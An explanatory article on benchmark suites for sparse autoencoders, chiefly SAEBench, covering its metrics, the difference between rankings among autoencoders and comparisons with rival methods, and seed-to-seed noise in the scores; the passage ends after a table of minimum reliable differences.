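# Within-family comparisons and external baselines in benchmark suites for sparse autoencoders

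## What sparse autoencoders are and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger model, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs in the hope that each dictionary entry will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the profession of nurse. They have proposed many variants, which they compare using benchmark suites that run the same tests on every SAE. The main suite, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), has eight metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, calls it the de facto standard.

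A suite like this mostly ranks SAEs against one another. One SAE can beat another even if neither helps anyone with a task, so showing that an SAE helps takes a different kind of comparison.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer uses that list and adds to its values. This list is called the residual stream, and its values at one layer form an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used for most of SAEBench's main results, the vector has 2,304 numbers and the model has 26 layers.

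Each of those numbers usually changes with many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates. Because only a few concepts matter for any one token, the model can give each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, with only a little interference between them. If this is right, the concepts lie along directions that nobody knows in advance. An SAE is an attempt to find those directions from unlabeled activations.

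Call the activation vector $x$. In the basic design, an encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and turns every negative result into zero (the ReLU function):

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

The list $h$ has one entry per latent. Dictionaries usually hold many more latents than $x$ has numbers; those in SAEBench run from about 4,000 to 65,000. A decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

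$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of $h$ is the amount of that direction to add. The encoder determines when a latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder determines what the latent contributes, so either one can be wrong without the other.

Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

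The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on one token, but a count has no useful gradient to train on, so the loss uses the sum instead. The decoder's columns have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 uses, on average, half a percent of its latents on each token.

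Most of the variants change the way the SAE decides which latents stay on:

- ReLU SAEs are the basic design above, with sparsity coming only from the penalty.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that rule across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer.
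- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for every latent; a value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, Chanin found thresholds between 2.59 and 16.76.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first block of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two blocks together, and so on, which encourages broad concepts to settle early in the dictionary and narrow ones later. SAEBench's version also uses the BatchTopK rule.

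SAEBench also covers Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates, and P-anneal SAEs, which change the shape of the sparsity penalty as training progresses.

### Why every score is a proxy

The true features of a language model, if it has a definite set of them, are unknown, so researchers cannot grade an SAE by comparing its latents with them. Chanin takes this to be the reason benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning.

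The right answers are known in some settings, but none of these involve real language models. Some researchers have used models that play chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides them. Others generate artificial activations from their own dictionary of directions. For example, SynthSAEBench-16k, which Chanin uses, mixes 16,384 known directions, so researchers can measure how many an SAE recovers. An SAE that does well on artificial activations may or may not do well on Gemma.

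A low training loss doesn't show that an SAE explains anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could, in theory, reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token. It would have no error and be as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing because it could store each activation whole.

Researchers score SAEs on tasks that should go well if the latents are good. Most of SAEBench's metrics depend on labelled concepts (a profession, a language, a first letter), so they cover only the handful of latents connected with those concepts. The quality of the remaining thousands hardly affects the scores.

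### Reconstruction and readability

The oldest test is to see how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. SAEBench's code runs the language model over web text in three conditions: untouched, with $\hat{x}$ substituted for $x$, and with $x$ set to zero ("zero-ablated"). In each condition it records the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that really comes next. With $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^{*}$ and $H_0$ for the three losses,

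$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

In an invented example, the loss is 2.5 for the untouched model, 2.8 with the SAE in place and 10 after zero-ablation, so the score is (2.8 − 10) / (2.5 − 10) = 0.96. Much of that score comes from using zero-ablation as the floor, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A 0.3 rise in loss (in natural-log units) means that the model gives the correct next token about 26 percent less probability on a typical prediction, which is a lot of damage for a score of 0.96.

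Loss recovered also means little without L0, because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are allowed to fire. Researchers therefore train each architecture at several levels of sparsity and plot loss recovered against L0. An architecture does best on this test if its curve lies above the others at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering at least the L0 range from 20 to 200. They recommend the same practice across the suite because many of the other metrics also vary with L0.

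Automated interpretability uses a language model to estimate whether a person could say what a latent responds to. The code draws 1,000 latents at random, excluding those that never fire. For each latent, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the published settings) writes a short description based on passages with the activating tokens highlighted. The model then gets the description and 14 new passages without highlights, and predicts which ones will activate the latent. Two of these passages come from the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted by activation strength, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

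If none of the ten random passages in the test set activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of 14, or 0.71. A score of 0.8 is therefore much less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The metric rewards descriptions that predict when a latent fires, but it does not measure what the latent does to the model's output.

### Finding concepts

k-sparse probing tests whether an SAE has gathered a known concept into a few latents. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's activations; a k-sparse probe sees only k latents. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a European Parliament text, the programming language of a file, and the topic of a news story. For each task there are 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

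The SAE encodes every text, and SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the tokens. It then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, fits a logistic regression to those k averages, and reports accuracy on the test texts. SAEBench does this for k of 1, 2 and 5 but focuses on k = 1, where a high score means that a single latent is nearly enough to classify the texts. The SAE is trained without labels, but labels are used afterwards to choose the latents and fit the regression.

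The current *SAE Bench* software package lists a second version of this test, called "SAE Probes". According to Chanin, it increases the number of datasets from five to 113 and uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise the probe.

Sparsity encourages a failure called feature absorption. The 2024 launch post for *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues illustrates it with a latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so activating both latents is redundant. The SAE can activate one fewer by building the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. Someone who inspects the general latent will then find what looks like a clean S detector, except that it fails on some words for no apparent reason.

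To measure this, the code trains an ordinary probe on the residual stream for each first letter and treats the probe's direction $p$ as the truth. It finds the SAE's main latent for the letter by sparse probing, and adds further latents to the main set as long as each one improves the classifier's F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) by more than 0.03. Then it goes through the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Where the main latents supply less of direction $p$ than the activation contains, it works out how much the other latents are supplying:

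$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, "main" is the set of main latents and "abs" is the set of latents that make up the shortfall. In the published settings, any latent outside "main" that points even slightly along $p$ can belong to "abs". If the latents in "main" supply one unit and those in "abs" supply three, the token's absorption is 0.75. Tokens without a shortfall count as zero. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so that higher is better, as elsewhere. The metric covers only spelling, and the suite does not directly measure absorption between, say, "pig" and "mammal".

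### Changing concepts

The remaining four metrics involve an intervention: the code alters some latents and checks whether the right thing changes and other things stay put.

Huang and colleagues devised RAVEL to test interpretability methods in general, using facts about entities. SAEBench uses cities (country, continent, language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field, gender), and keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. For example, the aim might be to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a binary mask selects certain latents. The code copies their values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which then completes the prompt.

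The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes to the new value, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. SAEBench's main figure, the disentanglement score, is the mean of the two. On one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, which gives a mean of 0.706. The mask is trained with supervision on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, so RAVEL evaluates the SAE together with a mask optimized for it.

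Unlearning tests whether someone can use an SAE to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The inputs are biology text to forget, ordinary text to retain, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and unrelated subjects. The code finds latents that fire often on the biology text and rarely on the ordinary text, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. An SAE does well if the model's accuracy falls a lot on the hazardous questions but barely changes on the others.

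Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are stricter tests of whether all the latents for a concept have been found. Changing one or two latents by a large amount may alter a model's behaviour even when a dozen others carry the same concept. SCR and TPP only set latents to zero, so they remove a concept only if the code selects nearly all the latents that carry it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both metrics in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, building on SHIFT, a procedure in which a person reviews the latents that influence a classifier and switches off the ones that seem irrelevant.

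SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. In one of its tasks the training set holds biographies of male professors and female nurses and nobody else, so a probe that should learn profession learns gender as well. A second probe, which learns gender alone, supplies the means of finding the latents to remove. Each latent $a$ gets an attribution score:

$$I(a) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

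The first factor is how far the latent's direction $d_a$ pushes the gender probe, whose weights are $P$. The second is how much more the latent fires, on average, for one gender than for the other. A latent that fires constantly for both gets a low score however well it lines up with the probe. The code sets the n latents with the largest absolute scores to zero and runs the biased profession probe on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses. SCR is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

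$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data to predict profession. Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 0.60, removing the latents raises it to 0.75, and the unbiased probe reaches 0.95. The score is 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43, which means the SAE closed 43 percent of the gap. If the removal also damages information the probe uses to predict profession, accuracy can fall below $A_{\text{base}}$ and make the score negative.

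SAEBench computes SCR for several values of n up to 500. It focuses on n = 20 because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand, while Chanin treats 10 as the canonical setting. In the standard version, no person or language model checks the chosen latents. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tried a variant in which a language model discarded latents it judged irrelevant to the concept being removed, and the scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81. This correlation is decent support for omitting the filter, though individual SAEs could still rank differently under the two versions.

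TPP drops the need for a biased dataset. It takes several classes of the same kind, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and trains one probe for each. For class $i$ the code finds the latents that contribute most to that class's probe, sets them to zero, and measures what happens to every probe. Writing $A_j$ for the normal accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s latents,

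$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

This is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the rest. If the dentist probe drops by 0.20 when the dentist latents go, and the other four drop by 0.02, dentist contributes 0.18. (The SAEBench paper prints the differences inside the brackets the other way round, which would make good scores negative. The published scores are positive, and Chanin's description in words matches the form above.)

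An SAE never reconstructs its input exactly, and in SCR and TPP the reconstruction error could affect the probes by itself. The code therefore computes the error before the intervention and adds it back afterward, so that only the chosen latents change. RAVEL leaves the error out because Karvonen and colleagues found that including it tended to lower the scores.

### What to compare a score with

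These scores mean little on their own. An SCR of 0.43, for example, can only be judged against other results on the same task.

A within-family comparison tests SAEs only against other SAEs, for instance a TopK SAE against a Matryoshka SAE on the same layer of the same model and at a similar L0. SAEBench mainly provides comparisons of this kind. Its documentation recommends testing a new method "alongside directly comparable baselines", and these baselines are mostly other SAEs. Elsewhere in machine learning, "baseline" often means a simple method of a different kind.

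A control is an SAE with some or all of the learning removed, either from the SAE itself or from the language model under it. Chanin's controls include one that keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions, so that every latent fires at the right moment but adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Another has random weights and a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the real SAE. It is also possible to apply the usual SAE training to a language model that was never trained. Comparing a real SAE's score with a control's shows how much of it is due to training.

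External baselines use no SAE, and they vary widely in strength. Raw-basis baselines are among the weakest. They treat something already present in the model as a dictionary of latents: individual neurons, single channels of the residual stream, or principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They are easy to run because the software accepts any object that can encode and decode. Karvonen and colleagues fitted principal components to 200 million activations and ran them through the suite. The components reconstruct activations perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every token, so L0 is roughly the full width of the model. If an SAE beats these baselines, its latents line up with concepts better than the model's own coordinates do. This is useful to know, but the comparison is weak because someone who needed to detect French text, for example, would not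 limit themselves to one principal component.

A rival method is what a competent person would use for the task without an SAE, given the same data and model access. For classifying text, it may be a dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector. For changing how a model writes, it may be a prompt. For removing gender information from a classifier, it may be a concept-erasure method such as LEACE, which removes linearly decodable information about a concept from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) mention LEACE and several related methods, but say they aimed to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure methods.

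A ceiling is a reference score from a method that gets direct supervision or the true answer; papers also call it a skyline or an oracle. The SCR formula includes one, $A_{\text{oracle}}$. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues obtained a ceiling of 0.87 by training a method that learns its own attribute directions along with the mask.

Whether a method serves as a ceiling for SAEs or as a competing baseline can depend on what data the user has. In the invented SCR case, training the probe with 0.95 accuracy requires unbiased biographies labeled with professions. A user with that data would train the probe and have no reason to use an SAE. If the user has only the biased set and some gender labels, they can't train that probe, and the fair comparison is with an erasure method that uses the same gender labels. Suppose such a method brought the biased probe's accuracy to 0.80. The SAE, at 0.75,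 might still rank above every other SAE, but its usefulness, meaning its gain over the best available method without an SAE, would be minus five points of accuracy.

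## What SAEBench compares, and what a ranking of autoencoders can show

Alongside its eight metrics, SAEBench includes more than 200 SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, because public SAEs tend to differ in several ways at once. When they first compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope in December 2024, they warned that the two groups differed in training text, the amount of it and context length. Any of these differences could have caused a gap in the scores.

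### A controlled set of SAEs

The set covers all seven architectures introduced above. Each comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target sparsities, which double from an L0 of 20 to 640. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a research model with less than a tenth as many parameters. Every combination of these options would give 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs.

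Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text dataset, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. So if a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE of equal width and L0 score differently, the architecture is the most likely cause, apart from noise.

The match is imperfect in two ways. Training with a sparsity penalty doesn't set L0 directly, so the resulting SAEs sometimes miss the target, and comparing whole curves is safer than comparing single SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also fixed the number of training tokens and let computation grow with dictionary size, so a 65k SAE used roughly 16 times as much computation as a 4k one. This doesn't affect comparisons between architectures at the same width, but a wide SAE's lead over a narrow one is partly due to the extra computation.

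### Where Matryoshka SAEs lead

SAEBench's main result is that Matryoshka SAEs score best on five of the eight metrics: feature absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. This holds among the 65k-width SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30 to 40 percent on absorption and SCR.

Matryoshka SAEs do this while reconstructing slightly worse than several other designs. When L0 is below 100, the order on loss recovered, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Most earlier work judged SAE designs by reconstruction alone, which would have put Matryoshka fifth out of seven, so the result is a good argument for a suite with more than one metric.

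Matryoshka's lead also grows with dictionary width. As dictionaries expand from 4k to 65k latents, absorption gets worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. When the number of removed latents stays fixed, SCR falls for most architectures but generally rises for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the cause is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower latents in a large one. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE still have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which may keep the broad latents from splitting.

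One possible explanation for the SCR result is that 20 latents make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500, and most architectures without nesting still got worse with width. The plain ReLU SAEs improved with width, but from the lowest scores of any architecture.

I would not lean too hard on the phrase "five of eight", for several reasons.

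Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious in their own summary of the results, from March 2025. They credit Matryoshka with the best scores on four metrics and "near best" on sparse probing, but add that the gains may shrink or vanish at smaller widths. Wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the highest one-latent probing scores in the collection, and Matryoshka often loses its lead on other metrics in that L0 range too. Matryoshka shows no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this model is too small to represent professions and spelling well enough for the metrics to work properly. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

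Counting wins also combines the metrics into one score, with a weight of one for each metric. Karvonen and colleagues advise against any single overall score because the weights would be arbitrary. SCR and TPP are closely related, so a design that improves one may well improve both. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either to evaluate SAEs. Without them, Matryoshka would lead on three of the six remaining metrics, one of them narrowly.

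### The reference points that use no SAE

SAEBench does contain comparisons with things other than SAEs. The table lists what Karvonen and colleagues report for each metric.

| Metric | Reference points without an SAE | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Untouched model (score 1) and zero-ablated model (score 0); principal components, with perfect reconstruction at an L0 near 2,304 | None |
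| Automated interpretability | MLP neurons, principal components and residual-stream channels, all well below the SAEs | None |
| k-sparse probing | Principal components; residual-stream channels, at 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B | None on Gemma-2-2B; a residual-stream probe reaches 0.94 on Pythia-1B |
| Feature absorption | Principal components; the first-letter probe that the metric treats as the truth | None |
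| RAVEL | Principal components; a supervised method, at 0.87 | The supervised method can serve as one |
| Unlearning | Principal components; the model before the intervention | None |
| SCR | Principal components; the biased probe (score 0) and the oracle probe (score 1) | None |
| TPP | Principal components; each probe before the intervention | None |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the only baseline used throughout the suite. Karvonen and colleagues include it in all their charts but report hardly any of its scores in the text; the *SAE Bench* documentation links to the full results. The comparison is uneven because PCA on Gemma-2-2B yields at most 2,304 components, while a 65k SAE offers about 28 times as many latents to choose from. PCA's L0 is also too high to compare it with an SAE at equal sparsity.

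In sparse probing, a probe on a single residual-stream channel at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B reaches an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs do much better. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU SAEs with 16k latents on the same layer and ran SAEBench's default tests on them. The best single latent averaged about 0.81 across the tasks. These SAEs are much denser than usual, with an L0 of around 900 to 1,300, but their lead over a single channel is large. Karvonen and colleagues report that the lead over PCA grows as k rises from 1 to 5.

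These are clear wins, but only over raw-basis baselines. For someone who wants to classify text, the accuracy of a probe on the model's residual stream is more relevant. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such figure, 94 percent for the trained Pythia-1B, in an appendix that compares SAEs on that model with SAEs on a randomly initialised copy. They give no such figure in the text for Gemma-2-2B, the model they use for their main results.

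Automated interpretability has the most baselines. Karvonen and colleagues gave the judge descriptions of MLP neurons (the units in each layer's feed-forward block), principal components and residual-stream channels. Gemma Scope SAEs clearly beat all three, though the researchers call the channels a notably weak baseline.

RAVEL's reference, Multitask Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), is the strongest in the suite. It is the supervised method that set the ceiling of 0.87. Training the SAE's mask also requires labelled examples of which attribute should change and which should stay, so anyone who can train the mask has the kind of data MDAS needs and could use MDAS instead. The ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues scored about 0.64. The gap of 0.23 overstates the disadvantage of a good SAE, because ReLU does worst of all architectures on this metric and MDAS trained for ten passes over its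 data, against two for the mask. RAVEL still gives SAEBench's clearest comparison with a method someone might use in place of an SAE. SCR's oracle probe is not such an alternative, because it learns from unbiased data, which someone who needs to remove a bias usually lacks.

In a sentence they added for the published version, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that "baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark tasks", refer the reader to Appendix D for details, and explain that they keep these tasks to cover a diverse range of criteria. They don't name the tasks.

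Appendix D gives little support for the paper's statement that SAEs do worse than other methods on several tasks. It describes four references that could count as outperforming SAEs. PCA reconstructs perfectly, but only by giving up sparsity. The oracle probe in SCR and the first-letter probe in the absorption metric are assumed as standards in those metrics, so neither is tested against SAEs. The fourth, MDAS on RAVEL, has a measured score. For most of the tasks, then, a reader can't learn from the paper which methods do better than SAEs or by how much.

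Some of the missing baselines matter more than others. Absorption is a defect of SAEs, so it makes little sense to ask for a rival method there. Karvonen and colleagues describe both absorption and sparse probing as diagnostic. But people want unlearning and bias removal for their own sake and have other ways of doing them, and the paper reports no scores for those other methods.

### Rank and usefulness

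Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores of the SAEs on some task and $r$ for the score of the best method that uses no SAE. A ranking depends only on the differences $s_i - s_j$. Usefulness depends on

$$u = \max_i s_i - r$$

and above all on whether $u$ is positive. Adding the same amount to every SAE's score leaves the ranking exactly as it was, while $u$ can go from negative to positive. No ranking of SAEs, however precise, can therefore fix the sign of $u$.

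Three hypothetical SAEs have accuracies of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. If a baseline that doesn't use SAEs scores 0.65, even the worst SAE is worth using, and the best beats the baseline by nine points. If the baseline scores 0.94, the best SAE trails it by 20 points. Switching from the worst SAE to the best would then gain four points, while switching to the baseline would gain 24. The SAEs rank the same in both cases. Their ranking affects whether to use an SAE at all only if the baseline scores between 0.70 and 0.74, for example at 0.73, where only the best SAE beats it.

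Even if rankings are treated as a measure of progress, we need a rival method's score to judge how far SAEs have progressed towards usefulness. A step from 0.70 to 0.74 covers four-fifths of the gap to a rival at 0.75, but only a sixth of the gap to one at 0.94. SAEs that keep improving might still overtake the alternatives in the end.

It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is this SAE better than that one? Other SAEs of the same width and L0 can answer this.
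- Did training teach the SAE anything? This takes a control, such as the SAEs on a randomly initialised model that Karvonen and colleagues tried.
- Is it better to have an SAE than to do without one? Only a rival method can answer this.

An SAE can rank first in its family and outperform every control, yet still do worse than an ordinary probe. Even the lowest-ranked SAE, however, may outperform every method outside the ranking.

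In the December 2024 post launching SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". This holds if another method is scored on the same task for comparison. Without that comparison, a high score shows that the SAE carries information relevant to the task, but the model's activations already carried that information. In a more careful footnote to the post, they say that the best technique depends on the use case.

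Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that $u$ leaves out discovery. A probe or an erasure method needs someone to name the concept and collect labels for it. SAEs train without labels, so they might find a concept that nobody had thought to look for, and could still be valuable for this even if they lose on labelled tasks. Six of SAEBench's metrics start from concepts or domains that the researchers chose in advance, so they don't measure discovery. Automated interpretability tests randomly chosen latents, but it checks whether a description predicts when a latent fires, and a latent for something trivial can pass that test. If discovery is the main reason to use SAEs, neither the rankings nor most of the missing baselines would show whether SAEs are useful for it. The suite would need a task in which people try to find something unknown with and without an SAE.

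### What comparisons among SAEs are good for

Within-family comparison is the right experiment for someone who designs SAEs, because they can hold the data, model, width and sparsity fixed, change one thing, and measure the effect. An external baseline would not help answer whether nesting the dictionary reduces absorption.

In the discussion below the announcement by Karvonen and colleagues, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16k latents on 200 million tokens costs about a dollar, and said that a run of this size is enough to test an idea like the Matryoshka SAE. Running all the evaluations takes about 115 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, according to the *SAE Bench* documentation. Karvonen added that SAE design could be a good early target for automated research, since each attempt produces a numerical score. Such research would improve whatever the score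 measures, so it matters whether the score is an SAE's rank among other SAEs or its lead over a competing method.

SAEBench's rankings are directly useful to someone who has already decided to use an SAE and needs to choose one. In the SHIFT procedure, for instance, a person reviews latents by hand and can review only a limited number. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that smaller SAEs did better for a fixed number of removed latents when L0 was low, and that it remained unclear whether wider SAEs had an advantage even with up to 500 latents. For general use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but the best value depends on the task. TPP and RAVEL scores are highest above an L0 of 400, where individual latents are usually harder to interpret.

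The third use is finding defects, and the absorption results show that this can work well but can also go wrong. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which the field had adopted for their better reconstruction, had much more absorption than the older ReLU SAEs. They then improved their training of ReLU SAEs, and in the March 2025 results ReLU had the most absorption. They now believe that the early ReLU SAEs looked good because many of their latents were dead (never fired).

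The ranking had reversed because the ReLU SAEs had been poorly trained, which could not be seen from the score. Poor training or tuning can distort any comparison between methods, including one between SAEs and a rival method. A poorly tuned probe would make SAEs look better, just as poor training made the ReLU SAEs look better on absorption. The remedy was the controlled set, in which all the architectures get a comparable training recipe.

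### What later work compares

Later benchmarks and papers have mostly followed SAEBench's pattern. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to measure interpretability without a language model as judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, with each pair treating the same subject in contrasting ways. The benchmark encodes both stories with the SAE and averages each latent's activation over each story. The contrastive score is based on the latent that differs most between the two stories, and the independence score on the latent whose activation on this subject differs most from its average over all pairs. The final score is the sum of the two minus a quarter of a sparsity term.

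To validate the score, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores, which they treat as ground truth. The two benchmarks ranked 77.3 percent of SAE pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50 percent, and the rank correlation was 0.71. Without the sparsity term, these figures fell to 70.1 percent and 0.55. They chose the weight of a quarter because it gave the best agreement on these SAEs, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

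CE-Bench's baseline is its own score without the sparsity term, which is a simpler formula and not another method of interpreting a model. Its comparison of architectures covers 36 SAEs of six designs and leaves out Matryoshka, for which it had no SAEBench scores to check against. CE-Bench may well be a substitute for SAEBench's interpretability ranking that takes fewer resources to run. But agreement between the two rankings can't show that either tracks how useful the SAEs are, and because CE-Bench is tuned using the judge's scores, any flaws in those scores carry over to it.

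*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, one of the newest designs, which has no encoder. It works out the active latents for each input step by step, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to account for the same part of the activation. BeFOND beat every baseline on both sparse probing and RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 524,000 latents, it matched Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, while those SAEs were trained on 8 billion. It also kept improving with width where the others levelled off.

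The listed baselines are BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, plus another iterative form of sparse coding. These are suitable for testing the claim that BeFOND is a better and far more data-efficient SAE. Comparisons with them can't show whether BeFOND has also narrowed the gap to a dense probe, or to MDAS on RAVEL, though the size of the gain makes that an interesting question.

Ghosh and colleagues, who call SAEBench the standard benchmark for SAEs, asked how much training data an SAE needs. They trained four architectures on three models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. In both papers, "baseline" means another sparse dictionary, but two papers from one month are too few to establish what the whole field does.

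Many of the small-data SAEs scored close to the reference. On sparse probing, two of the ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.81 for their references. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAE training can often use far less data. The scores alone could also mean that the metrics don't capture much of what the extra data adds.

A direct comparison of the latents somewhat supports the second reading. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE and counted a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions were very similar. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores with largely different dictionaries, so a high ranking is weak evidence that any particular latent is a stable feature of the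 model.

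## How reliably the scores tell better autoencoders from worse ones

SAE designers can rely on a within-family ranking only if better SAEs get higher scores. Chanin tested this in a May 2026 audit of six SAEBench evaluations: the original sparse probing test, its newer version (sae-probes), automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit leaves out unlearning, which needs models tuned for chat, and absorption, which diagnoses one defect rather than measuring overall quality.

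A reliable score should change little when the same SAE is scored again, rise as an SAE trains, and track the SAE's true quality where researchers know it. Chanin tests these properties on different sets of SAEs because no single set would allow all the tests.

### Scoring one SAE five times

SAEBench's scores depend on random choices, such as which latents the language model has to describe, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Chanin ran each evaluation with five seeds on one JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, with 65k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in its scores is noise in the metric.

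From this spread Chanin derives a minimum reliable difference for comparing two SAEs that have each had one run. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which requires a wider margin than the normal distribution would:

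$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good SAEs should differ by more than this only about one time in twenty.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
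| SCR, n = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, n = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

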